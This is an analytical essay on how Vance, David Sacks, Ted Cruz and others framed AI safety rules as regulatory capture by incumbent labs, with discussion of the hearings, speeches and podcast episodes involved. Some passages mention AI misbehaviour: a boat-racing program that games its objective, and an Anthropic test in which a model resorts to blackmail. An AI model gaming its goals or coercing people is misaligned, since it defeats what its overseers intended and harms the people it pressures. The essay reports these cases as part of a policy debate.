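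The consistent reading does not fit well with other rules he supported. Vance co-sponsored the Kids Online Safety Act, which would require platforms to design their products to reduce harms to children. That law would also burden small platforms more than large ones, but he evidently thought that protecting children justified that burden. If so, he did not believe that a safety rule is bad whenever it burdens small companies more, and his disagreement with supporters of AI safety rules must be partly about how serious the dangers those rules address are and how well the rules would work. The capture argument does not resolve either question. Khan, whom he admired, supported regulating AI.

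A compute threshold could have addressed much of Vance's objection while keeping safety rules, but he did not say at the hearing what he thought of one.

Lieber pointed to a problem that may matter more. Dispersing power helps AI innovation if small companies can innovate, but hurts it if only large incumbents can pay for the energy and computing power. If the most capable models do require billions of dollars, light regulation will not produce many new competitors at the frontier, and the companies already there will face no serious rivals and little supervision. Startups could still compete in the applications built on those models, where Reed saw small firms doing well.

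### The Paris speech

Vance repeated the argument in his first major policy speech as vice president, at the AI Action Summit in Paris on 11 February 2025. According to the transcript in Roll Call's *Remarks* (2025), he said he would discuss AI opportunity rather than AI safety, the theme of an earlier summit. He said that restricting the technology now would "unfairly benefit incumbents" and paralyze one of the most promising inventions in generations.

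Later he told the assembled leaders that those "most aggressively demanding" regulation were "very often the people who already have an incumbent advantage in the market". He said that "when a massive incumbent comes to us asking us for safety regulations", leaders should ask whether the rules are for the benefit of "our people" or of the incumbent.

Any legislator should ask that question. But the answer can be both, as it was for Yandle's Sunday closing laws, and Vance did not say what a government should do in that case. Legislators should also ask it when companies want fewer rules, as some did in Paris. Adamson and Madhani (2025), in *JD Vance says AI is 'on par with the invention of the…*, report that Altman, who was at the summit, told Sky News that Europeans "don't have to regulate more". Richards (2025), writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, welcomed the speech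 as a "much-needed paradigm shift" away from treating AI as inherently a safety issue. These statements don't show what the labs wanted in 2023, but they suggest that by early 2025 large companies had little to fear from Vance's policy.

Miles Brundage answered the speech the same week in *Emergency blog post*. He had left OpenAI partly so that people would take his policy views more seriously, and he agreed that governments should watch for industry capture. But he pointed out that Big Tech was not alone in warning of serious near-term risks, citing an international scientific report that he thought was well protected from company influence. He added that chief executives kept warning of catastrophe under the Trump administration even without a strong incentive to do so. This is a good argument against the idea that the warnings were only a lobbying tactic, though chief executives might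 also repeat them to impress investors with the power of their products.

The best evidence in the speech concerned Europe's privacy law, the GDPR. Vance said that smaller firms had to choose between endless legal costs and the risk of massive fines, and that some had simply blocked European users. Like Reed's account of state privacy laws, this supports the claim that regulation can burden small companies more than large ones. Vance did not say that incumbents had asked for the GDPR. In the same passage, he complained about foreign governments "tightening the screws" on American technology companies, which meant defending some of the giants he criticized at home. He promised that American law would keep "big tech, little tech and all other developers on a level playing field". Andreessen and Horowitz had used the name "little tech" for their agenda.

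Vance's tone on safety had changed since the Senate hearing, where he called the concern legitimate before warning that others might exploit it. In Paris he said that nobody would win the AI future by "hand-wringing about safety", and added only at the end that this did not mean "all concerns about safety go out the window". He mentioned the online predator again, this time as an example of something governments may properly stop, unlike opinions they consider misinformation. He also promised to protect AI and chip technology from theft. Brundage, who admitted he was reading between the lines, guessed that Vance might accept light regulation aimed at the most extreme risks. The United States did not sign the summit's declaration on safe and trustworthy AI, which more than 60 countries, including China, had endorsed.

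Right after the passage on incumbents, Vance turned to political bias. He said that "governments, businesses and nonprofit organizations" had used AI to advance unpopular social agendas, and he mocked image generators that had shown George Washington as black. His complaint about nonprofits concerned those agendas, and he did not accuse any of them of lobbying for safety rules on a company's behalf.

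A supporter made that accusation for him the next day. The newsletter From the New World claimed that two billionaires, Sam Bankman-Fried and Dustin Moskovitz, had funded almost the entire AI safety movement and that the movement had shaped Biden's policy. Bankman-Fried, later convicted of fraud, had also been a major investor in Anthropic. The newsletter inferred from this a "symbiotic relationship" between campaigners for strict regulation and a leading lab. A shared funder is a good reason to look for coordination, but it does not show that Anthropic told the non-profits what to say, or that they would have said anything different without the money. The newsletter also relied on what it called a rumor that Bankman-Fried had mentored Anthropic's chief executive. It presented all this as proof that Vance was right, although he had said nothing about the movement or its donors.

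Vance's promise that American AI would be "free from ideological bias" drew criticism from free-market writers who otherwise liked the speech. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called it his most concerning assertion and wrote of the speech, "A pure hands-off approach, this is not." Officials enforcing the promise would have to decide which answers are biased and check whether companies' models give them. A startup would have to pay to comply, as it would with a safety test, and a large company would be better placed to influence the definition of bias, so Vance's own warning about incumbents applies here too. Hodges (2025), in *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda*, was more sympathetic and took the speech as a rebuke to Big Tech as much as to the European Union and the Chinese Communist Party.

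Vance's later remarks were more about the politics and products of AI companies than about their lobbying. He told a Bitcoin conference in May 2025 that people sometimes described cryptocurrency as a conservative technology and AI as "a left-leaning or a communist technology". eWeek's *JD Vance at Bitcoin Event Weighs In On Whether AI Is Communist* reports that he thought this too simple but partly true, because smart right-wing people in technology tended to be drawn to crypto and smart left-wing people to AI. Thiel had made a similar remark years earlier. Gizmodo reports that after Altman announced that ChatGPT would offer erotica to adults, Vance criticized him by name and gave "increasingly weird porn" as an example of bad AI.

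## David Sacks and the All-In podcast

Vance made the regulatory capture argument in a handful of speeches, while David Sacks and his three co-hosts repeatedly discussed AI regulation on their weekly podcast, All-In, from 2023 onward.

Sacks was chief operating officer of PayPal in its early days and later founded the venture capital firm Craft Ventures, according to Fortune (2025). His podcast, All-In, is a conversation among four wealthy friends. Jason Calacanis, an early investor in Uber, moderates. Chamath Palihapitiya is a former Facebook executive who runs the investment firm Social Capital, and David Friedberg founded the Climate Corporation, a farming technology company he sold to Monsanto. Apple Podcasts' *All-In with Chamath, Jason, Sacks & Friedberg* lists their subjects as economics, technology, politics, society and poker.

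### The fundraiser and the Trump interview

*Silicon Valley’s elite descend on D.C. to celebrate Trump’s AI Action Plan* (Goldman, 2025) traces Trump's alliance with Silicon Valley to the support of venture capitalists with podcasts. On 6 June 2024 Sacks and Palihapitiya hosted a fundraiser for Trump at Sacks's San Francisco home that reportedly raised about $12 million. Two weeks later Trump was a guest on All-In. The two events probably made it easier for other investors in a heavily Democratic city to support him openly. They also gave the hosts a chance to lobby him. When Calacanis asked for a promise to admit more skilled workers, Trump said that foreigners who graduate from American colleges should get a green card with their diploma. Calacanis was himself a critic of Trump, so the hosts were not united behind the campaign.

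AI regulation had little to do with Sacks's endorsement of Trump. On the day of the fundraiser, he posted four reasons for it: the economy, foreign policy and the war in Ukraine, the border, and the legal cases against Trump. A month later, Andreessen and Horowitz named Biden's AI order as one of their main reasons for supporting Trump. Sacks mattered to the AI debate in 2024 mostly because of the people he brought together. He urged Trump to choose Vance as his running mate, and in December Trump named Sacks his adviser, or "czar", on AI and cryptocurrency.

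### Licensing and Biden's order

All-In took up the regulatory capture argument on 19 May 2023, three days after Sam Altman's Senate testimony, in which he proposed an agency to license and audit AI models (Fortune, 2025). All-In (2023) listed one part of the episode as "Sam Altman playing chess with regulators" and the next as "Regulatory capture angle". The chess metaphor suggests that Altman was asking for rules to improve his own position. The episode came out a few weeks before Andreessen published his essay on bootleggers and Baptists.

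Sacks saw the licensing proposal as regulatory capture, while Palihapitiya favored thoughtful oversight, according to All-In Podcast Summary's *Sam Altman plays chess with regulators* (2023). The summary is automated, so it is weak evidence of either man's exact words.

*Sam Altman plays chess with regulators* (2025), an All-In Predictions page that checks the hosts' forecasts, quotes Friedberg's objection that regulators had no easy way to track models and would not have one in five or ten years, "once these models all move on to the edge of the network". He meant that people would run AI on their own devices and keep changing it, so no agency could know which model was running where.

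Friedberg's argument is in tension with the capture argument, because a licensing rule that nobody can enforce can't do much to protect OpenAI from competitors. They can both be partly right, since a bank or a hospital would avoid an unlicensed model even if a hobbyist ignored the law. Licensed companies would keep their best customers, and people who wanted a model for a crime could still get one. That would be a good reason to oppose licensing, but it depends on Friedberg's prediction that capable models will run on ordinary devices.

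The podcast discussed Biden's executive order soon after he signed it that autumn. Summify's *Real estate chaos, WeWork bankruptcy, Biden regulates AI*, another automated summary, lists complaints that the order was broad, confusing and aimed at methods instead of outcomes, and a worry about regulatory capture. It attributes none of these to Sacks specifically. The complaint about methods fits some parts of the order better than others. The reporting requirement, for instance, did not specify how developers should train a model.

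### The Altman interview of May 2024

The hosts put the accusation of regulatory capture to Altman himself on 10 May 2024, while California legislators were considering SB 1047. One of them cited Gurley and said that OpenAI could afford to lobby and deal with regulation, but the startups the hosts invested in could not.

Altman replied that the rules could cover only models trained on computers costing more than $10 billion, or even $100 billion, and he did not think this would place "any regulatory burden on startups". He wanted an international agency to check that such expensive systems had undergone reasonable safety testing, and he compared the danger to that of nuclear weapons and synthetic biology. He said he was not worried about catastrophic harm from a model at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's best at the time.

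This was a good answer to the charge as the host had put it. A limit that high would have exempted every startup and probably every model that existed in 2024, so it could not have protected OpenAI from the open-source rivals it then had. The rules would not have applied to OpenAI at first either. A suspicious listener could conclude that Altman wanted credit for supporting regulation without having to obey any, but that is a different complaint from the one about startups.

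A host then objected that the California bill and some federal proposals would let the government audit a company's software, including the model's weights, and require a "checkmark" before release. That overstated the California bill, SB 1047, which made developers responsible for testing and did not require state approval to release a model. Altman said there were "a lot of crazy proposals out there" and preferred something like aircraft certification, in which officials test what the machine does rather than read its code. He also thought a statute would be out of date within a year, while an agency could adapt.

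Altman had said he was concerned by most of the state proposals he had seen in California and "super nervous about regulatory overreach". So by May 2024, the chief executive whom the podcast had accused of playing chess with regulators shared many of its objections to state bills. He still wanted an agency to regulate the most powerful systems, and Stigler would expect the industry to capture such an agency. But anyone who claimed that the labs were behind state safety bills would have had to explain why the best-known lab leader was criticizing them.

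Sacks asked whether directors from the nonprofit world had clashed with directors from startups on OpenAI's nonprofit board, which had fired Altman the previous November. Altman, who had returned a few days after the firing, said he strongly disagreed with what the board had done but had never doubted its members' integrity or their commitment to safe AI. Sacks said afterward that there had clearly been "some sort of culture clash". He did not suggest that the directors were serving a company's commercial interest, and removing the head of the leading lab would be a poor example of doing so.

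Later in the episode Sacks attacked "safetyism" while defending campus protesters against people who treated offensive speech as a threat to their safety. He was not talking about AI, but by 2024 many people on the right already disliked the word "safety", partly because of similar arguments about speech.

Sacks's own view of SB 1047 and of existential risk in 2024 is harder to establish. *David Sacks, the AI threat is not *necessarily* overblown* (Khandelwal, 2024), a blog post by an admirer of the podcast, describes Sacks as calling the existential threat largely speculative and saying that people used it to justify unnecessary rules. Khandelwal cautioned that this was his own interpretation and that Sacks might have meant something else. No direct quotation from Sacks on the California bill supports it, and his much clearer statements from 2025 and 2026 don't establish what he thought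 during the 2024 campaign. Khandelwal replied to Sacks that many founders and investors with money at stake had also warned about existential risk, including Elon Musk, a friend of the podcast.

### From fear to approval

Sacks's full argument is that speculative or exaggerated fears about AI lead governments to require approval before a company releases a model. He argues that these rules favor the established labs that sell access to closed models and hurt open models, which cannot meet the conditions.

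Sacks explained the first step most fully in a radio interview as Trump's AI adviser. In the transcript, *David Sacks, President Trump's Czar On AI* (Hewitt, 2025), Hewitt asked him whether he ever felt like Oppenheimer after the first atomic bomb. Sacks said the comparison with nuclear weapons was "highly overstretched", because AI is mainly a consumer technology and anyone can use the best models on a phone. He accepted that AI also has military uses. When Hewitt brought up Skynet, the hostile computer system in the Terminator films, Sacks called the worry "pretty much in the realm of science fiction". He said a chatbot is "like a better web search" and does not set its own objective.

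The point about consumers is true but doesn't show that AI is safe. If a model could help someone make a biological weapon, putting it on every phone would increase the danger. The point about objectives is more relevant to a loss of human control, but a system that doesn't choose its own objective can still do harm if it picks a bad way to reach the one it was given. For example, an AI agent told to cut a company's costs may do so in ways the company objects to.

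Sacks had stronger evidence about jobs. He cited a Yale Budget Lab study that found no discernible disruption to the labor market in the 33 months after ChatGPT was released. The study is good evidence against the claim that AI had already caused mass unemployment, but weaker evidence against a forecast about the following five years, which Sacks had been attacking since the spring.

### The turn against Anthropic

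Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned in 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. When Barack Obama shared the warning, Sacks told Republicans on X that this was "part of an influence operation" to bring about global AI governance. He blamed billionaires who followed effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and whose donors have funded much AI safety work. He called the network the "AI Existential Risk Industrial Complex".

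The name recalls Eisenhower's "military-industrial complex". In 2023 the podcast had accused a chief executive of wanting rules because they would help his company, but Sacks now presented the company as one member of a group of donors with political aims, who were the driving force. He added that it was fine to be concerned about such a powerful technology, so long as people did not repeat the donors' claims uncritically. But a prediction about office jobs has little to do with existential risk. Sacks also offered Obama's retweet as evidence of coordination, though Obama may simply have found the article alarming.

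The hosts made similar accusations on All-In at about the same time. They complained that Anthropic had hired several of Biden's AI officials, and they linked effective altruism, Anthropic and the Biden administration to a plan for government control of AI. They also agreed more than once that the existential risk was real. That concession weakens their argument considerably, since people can warn of a real danger without a commercial or political motive.

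An ordinary policy dispute lay behind the accusations. Congressional Republicans had put a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws into Trump's budget bill, and Anthropic opposed it. Whatever its reasons, the company was getting in the way of a measure many of the administration's allies wanted.

The charge became specific in October. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and its head of policy, published an essay called "Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear". He compared himself to a child who is afraid of shapes in a dark bedroom. The child turns on the light and finds a pile of clothes, but Clark wrote that people who look closely at advanced AI find a real and mysterious creature. He recalled a boat-racing game at OpenAI in which an AI program learned to score points by circling and hitting the same targets, even while on fire, instead of finishing the race. The program met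 the objective researchers had set, but in a way nobody wanted. Sacks's comparison with web search leaves out this kind of failure.

On 14 October 2025 Sacks answered on X that Anthropic was running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and was "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy" that he said was damaging startups. His listeners already knew the phrase, since "State AI Regulation Frenzy" had appeared in the title of an All-In episode, Speak's *Biggest LBO Ever, SPAC 2.0, Open Source AI Models*.

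Clark's essay is not strong evidence for the charge. He wanted the public to press AI companies, including his own, to publish more about how AI affects jobs and mental health and about systems that misbehave. Disclosure rules can burden small developers too, but they are a much weaker barrier to entry than licensing or limits on open models, which the essay did not propose.

Amodei replied a week later with a statement on Anthropic's policy positions. He listed areas where the company agreed with the Trump administration and said it preferred a single federal standard to a collection of state laws. He argued that Anthropic would gain nothing from harming startups because it sells its models to tens of thousands of them. He also pointed out that SB 53, the California transparency law Anthropic had supported that year, exempted companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue.

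The first argument is weaker than it looks, because a company can want startups as customers but not as competitors, and most of the startups that buy Anthropic's models are not trying to build their own. The exemption is better evidence. SB 53 puts its main duties on large developers of the most powerful models, so Anthropic had supported a law that bound itself and its biggest competitors but left out nearly all of the firms it was accused of trying to crush.

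Sacks's claim about responsibility was easier to test than the old one about incumbents, because he named a company and what it had caused. It also needed more evidence. Under Carpenter and Moss's standard, he would have to show that Anthropic's actions could plausibly account for a good part of the state legislation. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, had also written SB 1047 a year earlier, when Anthropic asked him to weaken it. Anthropic's support may have helped Wiener with SB 53, but he clearly did not need the company to give him the idea.

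The accusation still spread through friendly media. On 3 November Andreessen and Horowitz had Sacks on their firm's podcast, and in the notes for the episode, *David Sacks* (2025), a16z promised to expose the "regulatory capture playbook being pushed by certain AI companies". In his December interview with Hewitt, Sacks returned to SB 53 without mentioning the exemption. He said Big Tech could "always afford to comply" while "little tech" would get tangled up. His better argument, which Morgan Reed had made about state privacy laws, was that fifty different sets of definitions and deadlines would be hard on a small company. Other states might also set the revenue limit lower or leave it out. These concerns support a single federal standard, which Amodei also said he wanted, so he and Sacks disagreed mainly about what a federal law should require and whether states should act before there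 was one.

By then Sacks also faced a conflict-of-interest accusation. Fortune reported that a New York Times investigation had found he was in a position to benefit personally from his government role, which he denied.

### Safety standards and open models in 2026

Sacks was still making the charge in August 2026, after he had left his White House post. The investor Gavin Baker said on All-In that several people he trusted had heard Amodei predict that Anthropic "might be the only private company in the world at some point". Fortune (2026) reports that Sacks called this "hubristic" and repeated his claim that Amodei's strategy was regulatory capture. Baker's account was secondhand, and even if Amodei made the remark, an executive can expect his company to win without wanting the government to block its rivals.

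Amodei responded on X, and the podcast devoted part of its 21 August episode to him. According to Shortform's *Dario Defends Himself, Datacenter Panic, AI Doomer Trap, Senate Toss-Up* (2026), the hosts complained that he had ignored the capture criticism for eighteen months but answered Baker quickly. If that summary is right, they overlooked his statement of the previous October.

The main subject was a proposal for a body like FINRA, the private organization that oversees American stockbrokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission. The industry pays for FINRA and helps run it. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had suggested something similar for AI, and Shortform lists Amodei, Altman and Musk among its supporters. Sacks argued that the new body would in practice be a government agency that had to approve each model before release, like the FDA for drugs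 or a DMV, the state office that issues driver's licenses.

His worry about waiting in line for approval goes beyond the usual argument about compliance costs, because the delay would hurt a startup more than OpenAI even if the test itself were free. If approval takes four months, OpenAI can keep selling its current model while it waits, but a startup with one unreleased model has no income and still has to pay its engineers. A high enough threshold for requiring approval would exempt startups from the wait.

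A body run by the industry is also the best case for Sacks's theory so far. Under most AI laws, incumbents have to influence an official or legislator. Here they would have seats inside the regulator from the start and could write standards that suited their own products. Sacks does not seem to have rejected the idea entirely. StationLM's *All-In with Chamath, Jason, Sacks & Friedberg*, a summary of another episode, credits him with five conditions under which such a body could avoid capture.

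Sacks also accused closed labs of manufacturing the fear that made the proposal popular. According to Shortform, his example was an Anthropic study in which an AI model resorted to blackmail. Sacks said the company had gone through more than 200 prompts to get an alarming result and then promoted it on 60 Minutes. Such a result is weak evidence of how often a model would blackmail anyone in normal use. It can still be useful to know that a model will do it under pressure, just as it is useful to know how a car performs in a crash test. The criticism is fair if Anthropic let viewers think the behavior was common.

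The last step of the argument concerned open models. Sacks predicted that governments would ban them indirectly, by applying the same safety standards to every model, including some standards that open models by design cannot meet. For example, a rule might require every developer to watch for dangerous use and cut off offenders. Anthropic could comply but the developer of an open-weight model could not, so the rule would make open models illegal without mentioning them.

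This argument is more careful than the claim that the labs want a ban, and it would hold even if Amodei was sincere in saying he did not support a blanket ban. It depends on what the standard requires. An open-weight developer could pass a pre-release test of whether a model helps with biological weapons. It could not meet a duty to monitor users, and legislators who adopted one would have to decide whether the danger justified losing open models altogether.

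Palihapitiya responded to the safety case for closed models by arguing that outsiders can examine an open model themselves, while the public has to trust Anthropic's description of its own models. Friedberg expected AI systems to begin improving themselves without human help, and thought that labs could then move to any country with chips, power and an internet connection. He wanted light regulation so that labs would stay in the United States, where the government would still have some oversight of them.

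## How Senate Republicans and the party platform described AI safety

Elected Republicans first objected to Biden's AI order on different grounds from the investors. In January 2024, three months after he signed it, conservatives were attacking it mainly as an abuse of executive power. Biden had made developers of the largest models report to the Commerce Department by invoking the Defense Production Act, a 74-year-old law that gives the federal government broad powers over private companies. "There's not a national emergency" on AI, Senator Mike Rounds of South Dakota said in Politico's *Conservatives prepare attack on Biden's AI order* (2024). In February, a coalition of state attorneys general warned that the order would centralize government control of AI and that officials could use this control to censor alleged disinformation, according to *State AGs warn Biden AI order could centralize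 control over tech* (Shaw, 2024).

Neither objection depended on what OpenAI or Google wanted. In July, senators combined both objections with the investors' complaint about incumbents. Ted Cruz of Texas, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, also complained about the donors and experts behind AI policy.

### Schmitt and Cruz at the hearing of 11 July

At the privacy hearing where Vance worried that safety rules would entrench incumbents, Eric Schmitt of Missouri said that only the largest companies could comply with sweeping regulations, "which is precisely why I believe big tech supports these proposals". He then described "an unholy alliance" between the Biden administration and Big Tech to crowd out future competition, according to the Senate Commerce Committee record.

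Schmitt inferred the companies' motive from their ability to pay. Carpenter and Moss reject inferring intent from effect in this way. Schmitt also named no company or proposal. The trade group NetChoice welcomed the promised repeal of Biden's order, which is hard to reconcile with an alliance between the administration and Big Tech.

He then said he feared that the administration's work on AI was "a backdoor attempt to use regulators to silence their political opponents". His example was a Federal Communications Commission plan to regulate AI in political advertising before the election, which he had opposed in a letter with Cruz, John Thune of South Dakota and Mitch McConnell. The plan had nothing to do with testing whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, though a voter could reasonably worry about officials policing campaign advertisements.

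Schmitt also said that mail fraud is illegal whether the criminal writes the letter with AI or with a pen. Andreessen Horowitz takes the same position, that the government should regulate how AI is used and not how it is developed. When Schmitt asked how regulation might hurt small companies, Morgan Reed, who spoke for small software businesses, gave the example of a federal agency that would license large language models. Reed thought the companies that got licenses would "just happen to be companies that state their value in trillions of dollars". Altman had proposed such an agency, but Biden's order did not create one.

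At the same hearing, another senior Republican treated the danger of regulatory capture as a reason to distrust the people asking for a safety rule. Thune instead saw it as a reason to write such a rule carefully. With the Democrat Amy Klobuchar and others, he had introduced a bill that set safety and security requirements for the riskiest uses of AI. He told Reed that the bill did this without a new agency or a government "stamp of approval". Reed called this risk-based approach "a great idea", though he also wanted a privacy law.

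Cruz had opened for the Republicans by arguing that governments had often "overstated risk in order to protect incumbent operators", who gave large campaign checks to the politicians in power. He accused the Biden administration of relying on "hysterical doomsday prophecies" and called talk of bias, misinformation and discrimination in AI "code for speech police". He said the American economy had been about the same size as the European Union's in 1993 and was now nearly 50 percent larger, and he gave part of the credit to the Clinton administration's hands-off policy on the internet. Google and Amazon also grew up under that policy, so light regulation can help American companies a great deal and still allow a few of them to become the kind of incumbents Cruz criticized.

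### The platform and its "Radical Leftwing ideas"

The Republican National Committee had adopted the party's platform three days earlier, on 8 July, and convention delegates approved it on 15 July, according to Ballotpedia's *The Republican Party Platform, 2024*. In it, Republicans promised to repeal Biden's order, which they called "dangerous" and said held back innovation and forced "Radical Leftwing ideas" on AI developers. They pledged to support "AI Development rooted in Free Speech and Human Flourishing" instead.

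These two sentences do not mention incumbents, startups or catastrophic risk. The Washington Examiner's *GOP platform distinguishes party from Democrats on tech matters* (2024) noted that they appeared under the heading "Champion Innovation" and contrasted their enthusiastic language about technology with the first Trump administration's fights with Big Tech over antitrust and speech. The Tech Oversight Project's *Big Tech* (2024), a briefing by an advocacy group, pointed out that the platform also omitted antitrust action against large technology companies. A party mainly concerned about incumbents' power would probably have mentioned it. The platform included the repeal the investors wanted for reasons that had little to do with competition.

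Horowitz said that he and Andreessen had discussed the proposals with Trump at a dinner, Fortune reported. He said this on the podcast in which the two investors endorsed Trump, where he also read aloud the platform's promise to cancel Biden's AI order and said it "sounds like a good plan to me". But Trump had already made that promise in late 2023. At one rally he also promised to ban the use of AI to censor Americans, according to Defense One's *Trump pledges to ax Biden's AI-safety order* (2024). The platform's wording is closer to that speech than to anything in the Little Tech Agenda.

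The party committee did not explain the passage when reporters asked, so it is unclear which ideas the drafters had in mind. Biden's order told agencies to look for discrimination in the AI systems they used. Defense One noted that the order did not address social media moderation, apart from encouraging watermarks and standards. Trump had signed an order promoting "trustworthy" AI in the federal government during the last weeks of his first term.

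Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the promise an unsurprising response to a president who had claimed "so much unilateral authority over AI policy" in a 110-page order when he should have worked with Congress. Rounds had made the same objection in January. It concerns presidential authority rather than regulatory capture, and would apply even if every incumbent company had opposed the order.

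### The draft order and its industry-led agencies

A week after the committee adopted the platform, the Washington Post's *Trump Allies Draft AI Order to Launch 'Manhattan Projects' for Defense* (2024) described a draft order that might replace Biden's. The draft included a section titled "Make America First in AI" and called for a series of "Manhattan Projects" to develop military technology, an immediate review of "unnecessary and burdensome regulations", and "industry-led" agencies to evaluate AI models and protect them from foreign adversaries.

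The draft was not official policy. A person familiar with the work told the Post that employees of the America First Policy Institute, a non-profit run by former Trump officials, had worked on it. The institute denied that the document was its official position, and the Trump campaign replied with an old statement that only Trump and his authorized staff could announce policy.

Still, the draft shows that some of Trump's allies were not firmly committed to the capture argument. They accepted that someone should evaluate advanced models, but proposed that the industry that makes them do it. If the frontier labs led the agencies, they would have the same opening for capture as in the FINRA-style body proposed in 2026. Startups and defense contractors would have that opening if they led the agencies instead. According to the Post, the military spending would benefit Anduril, Palantir and Scale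 AI, whose key executives had supported Trump. At the hearing, Schmitt had praised Scale's methods of testing models.

### Cruz's statement of 31 July

Cruz gave the most complete Republican version of the capture argument on 31 July 2024, when the Senate Commerce Committee met to amend and vote on several bills. In his prepared remarks, published in the committee's *Congress Should Not Allow a Big Govt-Big Tech Takeover of AI*, he said that "some wealthy and well-connected AI entrepreneurs and their corporate allies" exaggerate how powerful and dangerous their products are, and say they need the government to save them from themselves. He argued that their companies then "systematically place former employees inside the government" to write the rules, and that they "dutifully applaud" when officials create a bureaucracy to stop AI from spreading disinformation, promoting bias, speeding up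 climate change and even causing "the entire annihilation of the human race".

Cruz called the result "a tale as old as time: regulatory capture". He said Congress would protect large incumbents from competition and drive innovation to China, "unwittingly, or more to the point wittingly". While Vance had worried that incumbents might pressure Congress into a mistake, Cruz accused his colleagues of knowing what they were doing.

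The best evidence of applause from large companies concerned the Future of AI Innovation Act, the main bill before the committee, which Maria Cantwell had written with the Republican Todd Young. It would have given the government's new AI Safety Institute a basis in law. The newsletter Transformer reported that OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft had endorsed it that week. But Axios' *Senate Commerce leaders splinter on AI* (2024) reported that small companies supported the institute too. The bill also provided for voluntary guidelines, which a startup could ignore. Cruz had cast doubt on such guidelines at the earlier hearing, where he spoke of "supposedly optional best practices", and they can become requirements if customers or courts come to expect them. That would be a reason to watch what the institute published, and perhaps to limit its powers in the bill.

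Cruz had weaker evidence about former employees. In a letter of 1 July (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024), he named Paul Christiano of the AI Safety Institute, who had led a team at OpenAI, and Tantum Collins of the National Security Council, who had spent five years at Google DeepMind. Their careers showed a possible conflict of interest. To show that OpenAI or DeepMind had placed them in government, Cruz would have needed evidence that the companies sent them or kept influence over them afterward, because people also leave companies they disagree with.

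Cruz was joking when he ended his list with the annihilation of the human race, but he did argue that such dangers were "all theoretical" and that nobody had seen AI do that kind of damage. He wanted laws against harms that had already appeared, and pointed to his own Take It Down Act, which required platforms to remove fake explicit images of real people when the victims complained. The act shows that he would put duties on technology companies when a harm was concrete enough. He also named cybersecurity vulnerabilities among the risks that Congress could guard against now. That gives a reason to test models, as does Casado's standard of marginal risk.

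### The donors and the experts

The complaint about an unelected elite came largely from journalism. In footnotes to his letters of 1 July to several agencies, Cruz cited a 2023 Politico article about a "billionaire-backed network" of AI advisers in Washington and a New York Post article about effective altruists in the White House. He asked the agencies how they had carried out more than 100 tasks under Biden's order after hiring only 150 people for AI work.

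Cruz suspected that the agencies had used the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, which lets universities and some non-profits lend their employees to the government and keep paying them. Axios' *Scoop* (2024) confirmed that technology executives had helped fund dozens of science jobs in the administration this way. Agencies did not have to report these loans to the government's central personnel office. Cruz was right to object to that, since taxpayers should know who pays the people who advise officials, regardless of the advisers' views on AI.

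He then named two donors: Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, and Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder who, according to the New York Post, was paying fellows at the National Security Council and the Defense and Commerce departments. Cruz concluded from these two individuals' donations that "large AI technology companies" were shaping policy from the inside to advance "their own anti-competitive agenda". Moskovitz may have had private reasons for his donations, but the fellows he funded did not work for an AI company, and Cruz did not show that any company had chosen them or told them what to recommend.

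Cruz made the complaint most fully in a letter of 13 September to Jason Matheny, the head of the RAND Corporation, a large policy research institute. The letter, which the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) also released, contained all three charges. Cruz wrote that Biden's order would "protect powerful and established AI companies" and let the government decide what Americans could see and share. He held RAND partly responsible because Politico had reported that RAND staff gave the White House substantial written drafts for the part of the order that required developers to report their safety tests. A RAND spokesperson said the institute had only made initial recommendations for some provisions.

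RAND's influence on the order was a fair subject for an investigation. RAND had received $16 million in 2023 from Open Philanthropy, the foundation Moskovitz funds, and Cruz described Matheny as a member of the trust that oversees Anthropic. The public should know when a think tank that drafts a rule for the AI industry has such ties. Officials who hear about AI risk mostly from people with the same donor could also develop a narrow view of it, which is the concern behind the idea of epistemological capture.

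But Cruz claimed more in the letter than his evidence supports. He called Open Philanthropy "the charitable arm of these AI companies", meaning Anthropic and OpenAI, though neither company owns or runs it. His link between RAND and OpenAI was Tasha McCauley, a RAND researcher who had left OpenAI's board the previous November. She was on the board that fired Altman and lost her seat when he returned, so she was unlikely to be promoting the company's interests.

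Cruz based his third charge on misinformation research that RAND had done for the Department of Homeland Security. He used it to argue that the government's "woke AI 'safety' standards" would continue the censorship he saw in its dealings with social media companies. He described those companies as victims of coercion, and a page later he described the technology industry as the beneficiary of the AI order. The two descriptions could both be true if they applied to different companies or policies, but he did not say which ones he meant.

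In November, Cruz extended the charge to foreigners. He asked the Justice Department to look into European influence on American AI policy and singled out the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research organization, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz Calls Out Potentially Illegal Foreign Influence on U.S. AI Policy* (2024). Coulter reported for Reuters that Cruz called the regulations a product of the "radical left". The activities Cruz listed in the Senate Commerce Committee letter included speaking at the Senate's forum on AI.

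### What happened when the charges were joined

The accusations varied in scope. At the hearing, Vance mentioned only incumbent companies. The platform attacked left-wing ideas but did not mention the companies. Schmitt combined the two accusations, and Cruz also accused the experts and their donors. Outside Congress, the free-market group Americans for Prosperity quoted an activist, Brian Chau, who made two of the same charges. He warned that well-funded extremists could impose "unprecedented levels of control and censorship", and he objected to seizing control of personal technology "just because a few billionaires are kept up at night by science fiction".

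The charges are hard to reconcile. A company that wants to shut out startups has no obvious reason to want left-wing rules about bias, which would cost it money and annoy many of its customers. A donor who sincerely fears a science-fiction scenario is a Baptist in Yandle's terms, and calling him a bootlegger as well requires evidence of what he stands to gain. Cruz also gave two accounts of what "safety" meant. In July he described it as a fantasy about the end of the human race. In November he wrote that "technocrats and academics" defined safety risks as disinformation, bias and harm to the environment, which he considered political complaints.

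The Biden administration had made this second account easier to believe. In London for the 2023 AI safety summit, Kamala Harris asked whether it was "existential" for an elderly man to lose his health plan because of a faulty algorithm. She wanted governments to address "the full spectrum of AI risk", including misinformation. That was reasonable, but it grouped dangerous weapons with offensive posts. Republicans who had spent years fighting over the removal of posts then had reason to suspect that an AI safety agency would concern itself with people's opinions.

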